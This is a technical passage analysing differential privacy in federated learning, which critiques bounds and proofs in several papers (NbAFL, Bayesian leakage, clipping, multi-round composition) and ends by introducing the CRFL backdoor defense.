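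Suppose an attacker considers two candidate datasets equally likely. If seeing the weights raises the attacker's probability for one of them to 90 per cent, the leakage is 0.38. If the attacker becomes certain, it is 0.56. If the attacker starts with a thousand equally likely candidates and becomes certain of one, the leakage is 0.997. The leakage at certainty is therefore higher when the attacker knew less to begin with.

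Their case for such a measure starts from how reconstruction attacks work. An attack looks for data that would produce the observed gradient. Many candidates may fit about equally well, and prior knowledge helps the attacker choose among them. The earliest attacks started from random images. Later ones also used the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, then the pictures' labels, then the agreement between several reconstructions of the same picture. An attack that combined all three gave the best results on large batches. If the attacker knows that a picture shows a cat, starting from an average cat picture improves the reconstruction considerably. Differential privacy gives the same ε whatever the attacker knows.

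They also want a single scale for different kinds of protection. If a client encrypts its weights and the server lacks the key, the server's beliefs don't change, so the leakage is zero. They argue that differential privacy has no natural place for encryption.

These are good reasons to ask what a particular attacker learns, but the answer is not a guarantee. A client may misjudge the attacker's prior, and the measure is an average. For example, a procedure that publishes a client's whole dataset one time in twenty has a leakage of only about 0.16, even with a vast number of candidate datasets. Zhang, Gu and colleagues connect a worst-case version of the measure to differential privacy. If no release can raise or lower the attacker's belief in any dataset by more than a factor of e^ξ, the procedure is differentially private with ε = 2ξ and δ = 0.

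### The "no free lunch" theorem

Let L₀ be the leakage from the original weights and L the leakage from the noisy ones, both averaged over clients. The central theorem of Zhang, Gu and colleagues is

L₀ ≤ L + B · TV, with B = ½(e^(2ξ) − 1).

Here TV is the distortion distance, also averaged over clients, and ξ is the largest change, on a logarithmic scale, that any possible weight vector can cause in the belief about any dataset.

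The proof compares the attacker's beliefs before seeing any weights, after seeing the original weights, and after seeing the released weights. L₀ is the distance from the first set of beliefs to the second, and L is the distance from the first to the third. By the triangle inequality, L₀ is at most L plus the distance between the second and third sets. It remains to show that this last distance is at most B · TV.

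The attacker's belief in a given dataset depends on the vector w they see. By the definition of ξ, the strongest belief in that dataset that any w can produce is at most e^(2ξ) times the weakest. The attacker's average beliefs under the original and released weights are averages of the same function of w over two different clouds, so they differ by at most the gap between the strongest and weakest belief, multiplied by the TV between the clouds. Putting this limit into the formula for the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives at most B² · TV², so its square root is at most B · TV.

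Rearranging the theorem gives L ≥ L₀ − B · TV, a lower limit on leakage. Leakage must therefore stay near L₀ when the distortion is small, while a large distortion allows leakage to fall but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem thus only partly supports what Zhang, Gu and colleagues expect, which is that larger changes to the weights bring more privacy.

Distortion can be almost total without reducing leakage. Suppose a client in the million-weight example adds 1 to its first weight before every upload, and everyone knows this. The original values of that weight have a standard deviation of 0.001, so the original and released distributions are a thousand standard deviations apart and the TV between them is practically 1. But the attacker can subtract 1 to recover the original weights, so the leakage to this attacker is still L₀.

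The lower limit on leakage is also weak in large models. For the attacker who moves from even odds to 90 per cent, L₀ = 0.38. The attacker's belief in the rejected dataset falls from 50 to 10 per cent, a factor of five, so B is at least ½(25 − 1) = 12. At σ = 0.00001 in the table, the TV is 0.028, so B · TV is at least 0.34. The theorem's lower limit on leakage is then at most 0.05, although the noise is only a hundredth as long as the weights. At σ = 0.0001, B · TV is about 12, and the theorem no longer guarantees any leakage.

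The assumed factor of five favours the theorem. If the attacker applies Bayes' rule to Gaussian distributions whose centres differ between datasets, a weight vector far enough from one dataset's centre can make that dataset arbitrarily improbable. Then no finite ξ exists, B is infinite, and the inequality holds trivially. The Gaussian model makes the TV easy to estimate, but the theorem is informative only when ξ is finite.

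The proof uses the same function from weights to beliefs for both clouds, so it also assumes that the attacker reads noisy weights as if they were original. The inequality can fail for an attacker who takes the noise into account. For example, a client could discard its trained weights and upload a random draw from a fixed cloud that happens to match the one its training would have produced. The distortion is then zero, because the original and released weights have the same distribution. If the client would have drawn from that cloud whatever its data, an attacker who knows this learns nothing, so L is also zero, while L₀ is positive. Light Gaussian noise is different because it hardly changes the cloud of any dataset. When distortion is small for every dataset that the attacker considers possible, even an attacker who knows about the noise loses little information on average.

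### From distortion to accuracy

The theorem is named after a second inequality, which replaces the distortion with the loss of accuracy. Zhang, Gu and colleagues derive it by assuming that the shared model would be optimal without noise. They also assume a positive gap g such that the noisy model comes within g of optimal performance with probability at most TV/2. The loss is then at least g · TV/2, and leakage plus a constant times the loss is at least L₀.

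The constant is proportional to 1/g, and g changes with the noise. At σ = 0.0001 in the million-weight example, the distortion is almost complete, but the noise vector is only a tenth as long as the weight vector. If a network still works nearly as well with this noise, g is tiny and the constant is huge, so the inequality allows a large fall in leakage with a very small loss of accuracy. Because g and the constant are specific to one noise level, the formula also does not show how accuracy and leakage change as a client adds more noise.

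An upper limit on the loss of accuracy needs neither assumption. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, noise can lower it by at most the TV of the shared model. In the setting of Zhang, Gu and colleagues, where all clients draw their weights from the same Gaussian, this equals the TV for a single client, because averaging over n clients divides the variances before and after noise by n, and rescaling doesn't change TV. At σ = 0.00001, noise can lower accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points. A small distortion distance is therefore good evidence that a model still works, although a model with a large one may still work too.

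For Gaussian noise, Zhang, Gu and colleagues restate their theorem with q in place of TV. The main text of their paper gives

L₀ ≤ L + (B/n) · min(1, q),

whereas the version in the appendix lacks the division by n. The appendix is right on this point. The original theorem averages over clients, and n equal terms divided by n give one term, with no further factor left over. If the factor 1/n were correct, a thousand clients with B = 12 could not push leakage more than 0.012 below L₀, however much noise each of them added. The appendix carries an extra factor of 1.5 from the general theorem about Gaussians, which added noise does not need. The correct form is L₀ ≤ L + B · min(1, q).

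### Turning the lower limit around

A client needs an upper limit on leakage to choose a noise level. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2023) aim to supply one in *A Meta-learning Framework for Tuning Parameters of Protection Mechanisms*. The triangle inequality gives a valid upper limit, L ≤ L₀ + B · TV, but this limit rises as the client adds noise. This is because the measure includes every change in the attacker's belief, even one towards the wrong dataset, and an attacker who treats noisy weights as the originals may be misled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leakage, as they define it, can increase with distortion when the original weights reveal little, but they concentrate on the case where L₀ is large.

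For that case they replace the valid limit with 2L₀ − B · TV, which falls as noise increases. The replacement works only if B · TV is at most half of L₀, but their proof assumes only that it is at most L₀. With L₀ = 0.4 and B · TV = 0.3, the triangle inequality allows a leakage of up to 0.7, but they claim a limit of 0.5.

Correcting this step would not make the result useful. Where the proof holds, the corrected limit is between 1.5 and 2 times L₀, the leakage without any noise. The limit never drops below L₀ anywhere in the range the paper covers, so the formula can certify only privacy budgets that the unprotected weights already satisfy.

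Zhang, Kang and colleagues derive an optimal noise variance from this limit:

σ² = 100 · (2L₀ − budget) / (B√(Σ1/s_i⁴)).

The root in the denominator grows with the number of weights, so the formula gives less noise for a larger model. At a fixed clip norm and with equal spreads, the variance is proportional to 1/d^(3/2). The derivation requires q to be at most 1, which in the million-weight example means a σ of at most 0.00003. With that little noise, an observer can tell two opposite vectors apart as reliably as with no noise. A formula based on the neighbour distance would give the same σ at every model size, about 2 in this example.

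A client must know L₀ to apply the formula. The proposed method estimates it by running a reconstruction attack many times and counting how often it recovers each picture, so the estimate depends on the strength of that one attack. The analysis of the estimation error also assumes that the original weights have no spread. Under that assumption, every s_i is zero, any amount of noise gives a TV of 1, and the prescribed variance shrinks to zero.

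Kang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency in Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning*, define privacy leakage as 1 − TV. Their algorithms search for training settings that keep privacy leakage, accuracy loss and the resources used in training low. They test the algorithms on two image datasets with five clients. They justify the definition by calling 1 − TV a lower bound on Bayesian privacy leakage, citing the "no free lunch" theorem.

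The theorem gives the lower bound L₀ − B · TV, which matches 1 − TV only if L₀ and B are both 1. Without noise, the Bayesian leakage is L₀, which was 0.38 for the attacker with two candidates. In that case 1 − TV is 1, which exceeds the leakage, so it cannot be a lower bound.

Using 1 − TV as an optimisation target rewards noise that is too weak to hide anything. By the definition of Kang and colleagues, σ = 0.0001 in the million-weight example gives a leakage below 0.001, which is close to perfect privacy, even though an observer can still tell without error which of two opposite vectors was released. The client that adds a publicly known 1 to its first weight has zero leakage, although the server can subtract the 1 without any loss of accuracy.

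## Should clients clip their weights or the change in them?

Clients should clip the change, because its norm is usually much smaller than that of the weights. Clipping either one to norm C gives the upload sensitivity Δ = 2C. The guarantee depends only on Δ/σ, so the noise σ on each coordinate must grow in proportion to C to keep the same guarantee. Clipping the weights needs a larger C and therefore more noise.

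Wei and colleagues test their scheme on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 256 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 203,530 weights. A common rule draws each starting weight at random with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, which gives a weight vector of length about 23 before training begins. One hundred steps at their learning rate of 0.002, with gradients of length at most 1, change this vector by at most 0.2. Model clipping therefore needs C = 23 to leave the weights intact, while update clipping needs only C = 0.2 to leave the change intact. At μ = 1, the noise on each weight then has a standard deviation of 46 with model clipping and 0.4 with update clipping.

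Clipping the update instead of the weights doesn't weaken privacy, because the server already has the starting weights, and adding a known vector to a release doesn't change how distinguishable it is. The client only has to keep a copy of the starting weights while it trains. DP-FedAvg clips updates and adds noise to them. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, describes it as the de facto algorithm for differentially private federated learning.

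The two methods also distort an upload differently. Model clipping shrinks the weights towards zero, even if training has barely changed them. Update clipping moves the weights back towards the last shared model, so the client takes a shorter step in the same direction.

### Where training settles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare the methods on a model with a single weight x and three clients. Client i has the loss ½(x − b_i)², so its own best value of x is b_i. Two clients have b = −0.5C and the third has b = kC, so the best shared value is (k − 1)C/3. With C = 1 and k = 7, the clients' best values are −0.5, −0.5 and 7, and the best shared value is 2.

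Local training moves each client part of the way from x to its own best value. Let r be the fraction of the distance that remains, which is smaller if the client takes more steps or uses a higher learning rate. After this training, the third client's weight exceeds 1, and model clipping cuts it to 1. The shared model settles at r/(3 − 2r), which is below 1 for every r. No learning rate or number of steps can bring it to 2, because the average of vectors with norm at most C also has norm at most C.

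Raising C would remove this obstacle but require more noise. But model clipping can also miss an optimum that lies within the limit. If the third client's best value is 2.5 instead of 7, the optimum is 0.5. With r = 0.5, that client's weight still exceeds 1 in each round and is clipped, so the shared model settles at 0.25.

Update clipping does better on the original example if the clients do only a little local training. At x = 2, the third client's change is 5(1 − r). If r is at least 0.8, this is at most 1, so clipping changes nothing and the three updates cancel. With more local training, update clipping misses the optimum too.

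| Distance left after local training (r) | Model clipping settles at | Update clipping settles at | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that for every linear regression problem and every clipping threshold C, update clipping can reach the optimum with some learning rate and number of local steps. Their proof uses one local step per round and a learning rate so low that no client's update is longer than C at the optimum. The right learning rate depends on the clients' gradients at the optimum, which nobody knows before training, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to choose it.

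Clipping can even improve the result. In another of their examples, three clients' losses are lowest at 4, 0.5 and −1/6, and the shared optimum is 0 because the third client's loss is much steeper than the others. If each client trains to its own minimum, plain averaging does not account for the steepness and settles at 1.44. Update clipping with C = 1 limits the first client's pull, and the model settles at 0.67. With one local step per round, however, plain averaging reaches 0, while clipping settles at 0.5.

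### How much accuracy clipping costs

The bias from clipping comes from differences in length between updates. Clipping shortens the longest updates most, so clients whose data the current model fits worst lose influence. If all updates have the same length, clipping shortens their average without changing its direction.

The convergence bound of Zhang, Chen and colleagues splits this bias into two parts. One comes from the random choice of batches, which makes the length of a client's update vary. This part disappears if the client uses all its data at every step. The other comes from differences between clients and remains even then.

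They measured the loss of accuracy with C set to half the average update length and no noise added. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on handwritten digits (EMNIST) and on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The table gives the percentage accuracies from their conference version, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Dataset | Split | AlexNet, unclipped | AlexNet, clipped | ResNet-18, unclipped | ResNet-18, clipped |
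|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | First | 98.20 | 98.01 (−0.19) | 99.61 | 99.59 (−0.02) |
| EMNIST | Second | 95.60 | 92.00 (−3.60) | 95.43 | 95.33 (−0.10) |
| CIFAR-10 | First | 66.01 | 61.18 (−4.83) | 76.36 | 75.83 (−0.53) |
| CIFAR-10 | Second | 57.14 | 49.84 (−7.30) | 59.46 | 57.91 (−1.55) |

In the first split, each client has 500 pictures spread evenly over the ten classes. In the second split of EMNIST, two digits make up 460 of a client's 500 pictures, so the mix of classes differs between clients. The paper gives the second split of CIFAR-10 the same label, but describes clients with five pictures from each class instead of fifty. If that description is right, the larger losses on CIFAR-10 come from having less data, not from a different mix of classes.

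The architecture matters at least as much as the data. ResNet-18 loses little accuracy in every case, and its clients' updates have more similar lengths than AlexNet's, as the theory predicts. The number of weights does not explain the difference, since on the first split of CIFAR-10, a two-layer network with 616,000 weights loses 7.39 points, while ResNet-18, with 11.1 million, loses 0.53.

These experiments compare update clipping with no clipping. Zhang, Chen and colleagues state that model clipping reduces accuracy considerably, but they don't measure that reduction here. They base their argument against model clipping on the length of the weight vector and on the three-client example.

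### NbAFL, a scheme that clips whole weights

The best-known scheme with model clipping is that of Wei and colleagues, who call it NbAFL, for "noising before model aggregation FL". It protects individual records against eavesdroppers and trusts the server. One round runs as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the shared weights.
2. Each client minimises its own loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the shared weights, which discourages it from drifting too far.
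3. The client clips the resulting weight vector to length C.
4. The client adds Gaussian noise to every weight and uploads the result.
5. The server averages the uploads and adds further noise if the broadcasts need it.

To set the noise, Wei and colleagues take the sensitivity of an upload to be 2C/m, where m is the number of records in the smallest local dataset. If an eavesdropper may see L uploads from each client, the client's noise has standard deviation

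σ = L · (2C/m) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

For the average over n equally large clients, they also divide the sensitivity by n. Averaging reduces the clients' noise too, but only by a factor of √n. An eavesdropper may see all T broadcasts, so the server adds its own noise when T exceeds L√n.

Everything depends on the divisor m. With 1,000 records per client, it cuts the noise to a thousandth of what clipping alone would justify.

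### How far one record can move the weights

Dividing by m assumes that the vector minimising a client's average loss equals the average of the vectors that minimise each record's loss separately. Replacing one record would then change only one of the m terms in that average.

The average of the records' separate minima equals their joint minimum in special cases, for instance when every record has a quadratic loss with the same curvature. In general, a record with a steeper loss has more influence on the joint minimum, but steepness doesn't affect the average.

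A linear regression with one weight w shows how large the error can be. Take C = 1 and 100 records, each with an input a, a target y and the loss ½(aw − y)². Ninety-nine records have a = 1 and y = −1, so each of their losses has curvature 1 and its minimum at −1. The last record has a = 99 and y = 99, so its loss has curvature 99² = 9,801 and its minimum at +1. The joint minimum is the average of the separate minima weighted by curvature:

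w = (99 · (−1) + 9,801 · 1)/(99 + 9,801) = 0.98.

If the last record is replaced with a copy of the others, the minimum moves from 0.98 to −1. This one replacement changes the weight by 1.98, although the claimed maximum is 2C/m = 0.02. Clipping doesn't reduce the change, because neither value exceeds C in absolute value. The proof relies on an unweighted average, which for the original records would have been −0.98 instead of 0.98.

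Suppose the client chooses σ = 0.04. The claimed sensitivity then gives μ = 0.5, which would mean that an observer could correctly guess whether the unusual record was in the data at most 60 per cent of the time. But the two possible weights are actually 49.5 standard deviations apart, so the observer can tell almost certainly from a single noisy upload.

The penalty in NbAFL's local training reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of ½w², which pulls towards a shared weight of 0, the two minima are 0.97 and −0.5, which are still 1.47 apart.

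### What does limit one record's influence

Without the averaging assumption, a client that clips either its weights or its update must set its noise for the full 2C, though C is smaller for updates. This noise covers even a change of the client's whole dataset. Heikkilä (2024) points out in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* that client-level protection then doesn't depend on the number of local steps, because the client clips only after it has finished training.

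Dividing the sensitivity by m is valid if the client clips each record's gradient before averaging. Replacing one record then changes one of m terms, each of length at most C, so the average moves by at most 2C/m. *Privacy-Aligned Personalized Federated Learning with Compact Adaptation and Variable-Length Gaussian Communication* (2026) and *DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) both derive their sensitivity this way. In the regression example, suppose the client starts from w = 0 and clips gradients to length 1. The 99 ordinary records each have gradient +1, and the unusual record's gradient of −9,801 becomes −1. The average is 0.98 with the unusual record and 1 without it, a difference of 0.02, which equals 2C/m.

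This argument covers only a single step. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, stress that the client must compute all the gradients at the same weights. If it updates its weights after each gradient, a record also affects the gradients that follow, including those of other records. Batch normalisation, which rescales each record's values by averages over the batch, breaks the argument in a similar way.

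A client that takes several local steps can add noise at each one. Each step is then a separate noisy release, and the next step starts from weights that the noise already protects. Heikkilä notes that without noise between steps, even simply adding the lengths of one record's clipped gradients over S steps gives a total that can reach SC.

Gradient clipping also introduces bias. In the regression example, training with clipped gradients settles near −0.99, while the true minimum is at 0.98. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because a method that lets one record move the result by only 0.02 can't return −1 without that record and 0.98 with it. Van Dijk and Nguyen add that the bias may not fade during training. The average gradient is zero at a minimum, but the individual gradients generally aren't, so clipping with a C below their typical length still distorts them.

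A third approach needs no clipping but makes strong assumptions about the loss. If no record's gradient is longer than G, and the average loss has curvature at least κ in every direction, replacing one record moves the minimum by at most 2G/(mκ). This bound has the factor 1/m, with G/κ in place of C, but it applies to the client's weights only if the client finds the exact minimum. Neural networks, including the one in NbAFL's experiments, don't have losses that satisfy these assumptions.

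### Later work that keeps the claim

The claimed sensitivity is still in use. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, clip each client's whole model and take the sensitivity to be 2C divided by the client's number of records. Their noise formula also contains the fraction of clients sampled in a round, which they set to 1/n although every client uploads in every round. Full participation implies a fraction of 1, which would require √n times as much noise.

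Zhang, Chen and colleagues criticise NbAFL for its large clip norm and the noise this requires, but they do not criticise its sensitivity. They also list it among the schemes that protect whole clients, although its neighbouring datasets differ in a single record. Protecting a whole client would require a sensitivity of 2C, so even if NbAFL's record-level claim were true, its noise would be too small by a factor of m to protect whole clients.

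### The correction to NbAFL's convergence bound

Wei and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far the trained model's loss can be above the optimum after T rounds. Talaei and Izadi (2024) argue in *Comments on "Federated Learning with Differential Privacy"* that the proof of this limit uses an inequality in the wrong direction.

In the proof, one round changes the expected loss by at most λ₂‖∇F‖² plus noise terms, where ∇F is the gradient of the shared loss and λ₂ depends on the penalty and the shape of the loss. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a standard assumption in such proofs, ‖∇F‖² is at least 2l times the remaining gap to the optimum, for some positive l. Wei and colleagues replace ‖∇F‖² with this smaller quantity. Talaei and Izadi object that a term in an upper bound can only be replaced by something larger.

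NbAFL's bound shows convergence only if λ₂ is negative. In that case the original step is valid, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. The objection is correct if λ₂ is positive.

Talaei and Izadi instead replace ‖∇F‖² with its greatest possible value, β², which has the opposite problem. Their limit on the gap to the optimum is the initial gap plus λ₂β²T plus noise terms. If λ₂ is negative and T and ε are large enough, the limit falls below zero, which the gap can't do. If λ₂ is positive, the limit is valid, but it grows with the number of rounds, so it doesn't show convergence.

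Two of their smaller corrections are sound. The original paper divides a noise term by the strength of the penalty in one coefficient, and its sensitivity is missing a factor of 2. However, they keep the sensitivity's divisor m, and both papers make another error. The average squared length of a noise vector is the number of weights times the noise variance on each weight, but both papers multiply by the number of clients instead. For the network with 203,530 weights and 50 clients, this makes the squared length about 4,000 times too small, and it removes the dimension from the bound.

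### The values of ε in the experiments

NbAFL sets its noise by the classical rule, which its paper states for ε between 0 and 1. The experiments use ε = 50, 60 and 100, with δ = 0.01 and 25 rounds. Divided equally among the rounds, these values are 2, 2.4 and 4, still above 1. Even if the rule held at ε = 50, the guarantee would exclude almost nothing, since it would allow an event to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under one dataset as under its neighbour.

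If 2C/m were the correct sensitivity, a nominal ε of 50 would correspond under the exact condition to about 12 when the noise has to cover all 25 uploads from a client, and to about 166 when it has to cover only one. In the first case, the client adds more noise than it needs because NbAFL scales its noise in proportion to the number of uploads, which overstates how fast leakage accumulates.

The error in the sensitivity matters far more. If 50 clients share the 60,000 training pictures equally, m is 1,200. At ε = 50, with noise calibrated for a single upload, σ is about 0.0001C, so two opposite weight vectors of length C are about 19,000 standard deviations apart. The noise vector's length is about C/20. A sensitivity of 2C would make it 1,200 times longer, or about 56C, while clipping limits the weights to length C.

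## Does the distance grow or shrink over many rounds?

The neighbour distance grows with the number of rounds if a client takes part in all of them and an observer sees every release. A difference that enters in only one round can shrink afterwards because each later round of clipping and noise blurs it, but in large models it usually shrinks too slowly to matter.

### When an observer sees every release

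If each round adds fresh, independent noise, the evidence from different rounds adds up in the same way as the evidence from different weights. Over T rounds the KL is at most TΔ²/(2σ²), which is the value for a single release with

μ = √T · Δ/σ.

The rule holds even though each round starts from the previous round's noisy model, because the observer has already seen that model and clipping limits the next difference to Δ whatever the model was. Noise correlated across rounds needs a different calculation.

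At Δ/σ = 0.1, one release reveals very little, with a TV of 0.04. After 100 rounds μ is 1, and the observer's best guess is right 69 per cent of the time. After 10,000 rounds μ is 10, and the best guess is wrong about three times in ten million. Keeping μ at 1 over 10,000 rounds would require σ = 100Δ.

Many analyses add up ε instead of μ². The simplest rule, which NbAFL in effect uses, sums the ε and the δ of all rounds. Advanced composition is a better rule. Its leading term grows as √T in the version Annamalai (2024) gives in *It's Our Loss*. The table compares the three methods for Δ/σ = 0.1 and a total δ of 10⁻⁵.

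| Method | ε after 100 rounds | ε after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from μ = √T · Δ/σ | 4.4 | 92 |
| Advanced composition | 33 | 1,730 |
| Adding ε | 45 | 5,350 |

Both rules for ε overstate what a Gaussian release leaks because they start from a single pair (ε, δ) for each round. Here the mean privacy loss is 0.005 per round, while ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 0.34.

### Random selection of clients

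Federated averaging usually picks only some of the clients in each round, which makes any one client's contribution harder to detect. Suppose a client joins each round with probability q, and the noise is added to the sum of the clients' vectors. Along the direction of the client's vector, the observer must then distinguish N(0, σ²) from a mixture that is N(Δ, σ²) with probability q and N(0, σ²) otherwise. Annamalai uses this mixture to analyse training that samples records at random.

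When a client takes part in a round with probability q instead of always, the total variation distance (TV) for that round falls to exactly q times its former value. If a release is L times as probable when the client takes part as when the client is absent, random participation reduces that factor to 1 − q + qL. With q = 0.01, a factor of 100 becomes 1.99.

For small q and many rounds, the variance of this likelihood ratio gives the approximation

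μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(Δ²/σ²) − 1)).

With Δ/σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, a client that joined every round would have μ = 100. With sampling, it joins about 100 rounds, which gives μ = √100 = 10 against an observer who knows which rounds they were and μ ≈ 1.3 against one who doesn't. Most of the protection therefore depends on keeping the selection secret.

In federated averaging the server selects the phones, so keeping the selection secret gives no protection against the server. It also gives none against an eavesdropper who can see which phones upload in a round. The lower value applies to someone who sees only the averaged models and can't find out which phones contributed. The selection must also actually be random. If a phone joins whenever it is idle and charging, its owner's habits may make its participation in some rounds nearly certain.

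With very little noise, even secrecy stops helping. At Δ/σ = 5, a single release usually shows whether the client took part.

### When an observer sees only the final model

Someone who downloads the finished model sees one release instead of T, and the noise added in later rounds may hide what earlier rounds would have revealed. How much it hides depends on the training.

Consider two runs that train a single weight on neighbouring datasets. In each round, training multiplies the distance between the runs by r, the changed record adds a shift of Δ, and each run receives noise with standard deviation σ. If r is below 1, old shifts fade and the final model's μ approaches

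(Δ/σ) · √((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

With Δ/σ = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the limit is 0.44, however long training lasts. Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, behave like this because they pull any two models towards the same minimum. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) proves a bound of this kind for losses that are both strongly convex and smooth. Its analysis needs both properties for the bound to converge.

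If r is 1, as it is for a loss with a constant gradient, the shift and noise from each round persist at full size. After T rounds, the shifts add up to TΔ and the noise has standard deviation √T · σ, so μ is √T · Δ/σ. Seeing only the final model then reveals exactly as much as seeing all the releases.

Random sampling changes this comparison, because an observer who sees only the sum of the rounds then has less evidence than one who sees each round. Annamalai shows that some loss functions remove this privacy benefit. In the construction, the gradient depends on how strongly the previous model's latest noisy value points to one dataset, and each update adds this result to a running total in the higher digits of the weight. Each record contributes only a tiny part of this total to the update, so clipping doesn't change its contribution. An observer can then read the whole total from the final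 model.

Annamalai trained 10,000 such models, half on a dataset of ten billion zeros and half on the same dataset with a single 1 added. At ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, the leakage measured from the final model matched the theoretical limit for releasing every intermediate model. This rules out a theorem that hiding the intermediate models helps for every loss, but hiding them may still help for ordinary neural networks, whose losses aren't designed to record evidence.

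Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, find that hiding the intermediate models in non-convex training gives no extra privacy when batches are large relative to the noise. When batches are small relative to the noise, the leakage about a record seems to level off below the usual bound as further steps follow. It stays above zero, whereas for convex losses it falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T.

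### A bound that stays finite as training continues

In *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to prove that the final model's leakage stays bounded for non-convex losses too. They list eight earlier federated analyses that require the noise to grow without limit as training continues, a conclusion they consider almost unacceptable.

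In this setting, each of n clients takes S gradient steps per round, clips every gradient to length C, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights it uploads. The server averages the uploads, which reduces the noise on the shared model to a standard deviation of σ/√n. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. The loss may be non-convex but must be smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move.

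They split the difference that one round produces into two parts:

- *Data sensitivity* is the distance between two shared models that start the round at the same weights but train on neighbouring datasets. It is at most γ = 2 · (learning rate) · S · C/n.
- *Model sensitivity* is the distance that remains when two different starting models train on the same data. At a constant learning rate, it is at most r = (1 + learning rate · L)^S times the starting distance.

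The proof then constructs a third sequence of models that begins on one run and ends on the other. In each round, this sequence crosses some fraction of the gap between them. Each crossing costs privacy in proportion to its length, and the costs combine as the root of the sum of their squares. Sun and colleagues choose the fractions that minimise the total. At a constant learning rate, they obtain a limit that approaches

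μ ≤ (√n · γ/σ) · √((r + 1)/(r − 1)).

At r = 2, this is 1.73 times the value for one round, no matter how many rounds follow. The formula matches the one-weight example with r above 1. Each round multiplies the earlier shifts and the earlier noise by the same factor, so their ratio approaches a fixed value.

But under the smoothness assumption, r is only the most that training can stretch distances. A loss with a constant gradient satisfies the assumption for every L, and training on it doesn't stretch distances at all. With such a loss, if the changed record reverses a client's gradient in every step, μ after T rounds is √T times its one-round value. After two rounds, μ is 1.41 times that value, while the formula for r = 2 allows at most 1.34 times. After 100 rounds, it is 10 times that value, while the formula allows at most 1.73 times.

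The error is in the choice of fractions, which the proof requires to be between 0 and 1. With r = 2 and two rounds, the minimum uses a fraction of 1.2 in the first round, so the third sequence would overshoot its target and the proof would need a negative remaining distance. With fractions between 0 and 1, the best result at a constant learning rate is the ordinary √T growth.

The same problem affects learning rates that restart at the same value every round. It also affects the result for FedProx, a variant that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model. Its r is α/(α − L), where α is the strength of the penalty, which is again above 1.

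The result does hold when the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. The greatest shift in round t is then γ/t, and the sum of the squares 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. Sun and colleagues use the slightly looser limit 2 − 1/T. Ordinary composition alone gives this bound, so it also covers clients who see every broadcast model.

The bound stays finite because the updates shrink while the noise doesn't. Over 10,000 rounds, the updates can move the model at most 9.8 times as far as they can in the first round. If training does nothing to counteract the noise, it accumulates to 100 times its size in one round.

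Neither result covers what the server, or anyone who intercepts uploads, learns from individual uploads. Each upload has noise σ, while the average has noise σ/√n, but a record can move an upload n times as far as it moves the average. The μ for an upload is therefore √n times the μ for the average, or ten times with 100 clients. Sun and colleagues call the protection of uploads straightforward and analyse only the shared model. An analysis that relies on hiding the intermediate models also doesn't cover what participating clients learn, because they receive those models.

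Sun and colleagues tested a membership attack that intercepts uploads from 100 clients and tries to recognise ten of them. They report that with σ = 0.01 the attack recognised 40 per cent at round 200 and 70 per cent at round 1,000, while with σ = 0.1 it stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. They read this as evidence that leakage converges. However, the recognition rate for σ = 0.01 was still rising when the series ended, and a better attack might recognise more clients even where this one levels off.

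### How fast a single disturbance fades

Clipping the shared model to norm C gives a finite bound without any assumption about the loss, because two clipped models are at most 2C apart. If the server adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the clipped final model, then μ ≤ 2C/σ for someone who sees only that release, after any number of rounds.

The same limit on distance makes an old difference fade. Suppose two runs differ in one round and then follow the same procedure with the same data. If their models have a TV of τ, we can pair the two runs so that they hold the same model with probability 1 − τ. Where the models agree, the next round keeps them in agreement. Where they differ, clipping brings them within 2C of each other, and noise then makes their distributions overlap. One clip-and-noise step therefore multiplies the TV by at most

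2Φ(C/σ) − 1.

This number is an upper limit on the step's *contraction coefficient* and on how much of the KL remains. Training may pull the models together faster, but the limit doesn't depend on that.

| C/σ | Factor per round | Left after 1,000 rounds, at most | Rounds until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | practically 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.954 | practically 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.9973 | 7% | 256 |
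| 4 | 0.99994 | 94% | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.9999994 | 99.9% | 1.2 million |

The effect almost disappears as C/σ rises from 3 to 5. For large models, C/σ is far above this range unless the noise is much larger than the weights. To leave the weights intact, C must be about as large as their norm, which is √d times the size of a typical weight. This norm grows as √d if larger networks have weights of the same typical size, and more slowly if wider layers start with smaller weights.

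The digit classifier with a starting length of 23 would need σ = 7.7 to reach C/σ = 3, which is 150 times its typical weight. If the noise vector is only as long as the clip norm, C/σ equals √d, so a model with 25 weights has C/σ = 5.

### CRFL: a certificate against a planted backdoor

Xie and colleagues use this contraction in CRFL, their defense against backdoors. The server clips the averaged model in every round and then adds noise to it in all but the last.

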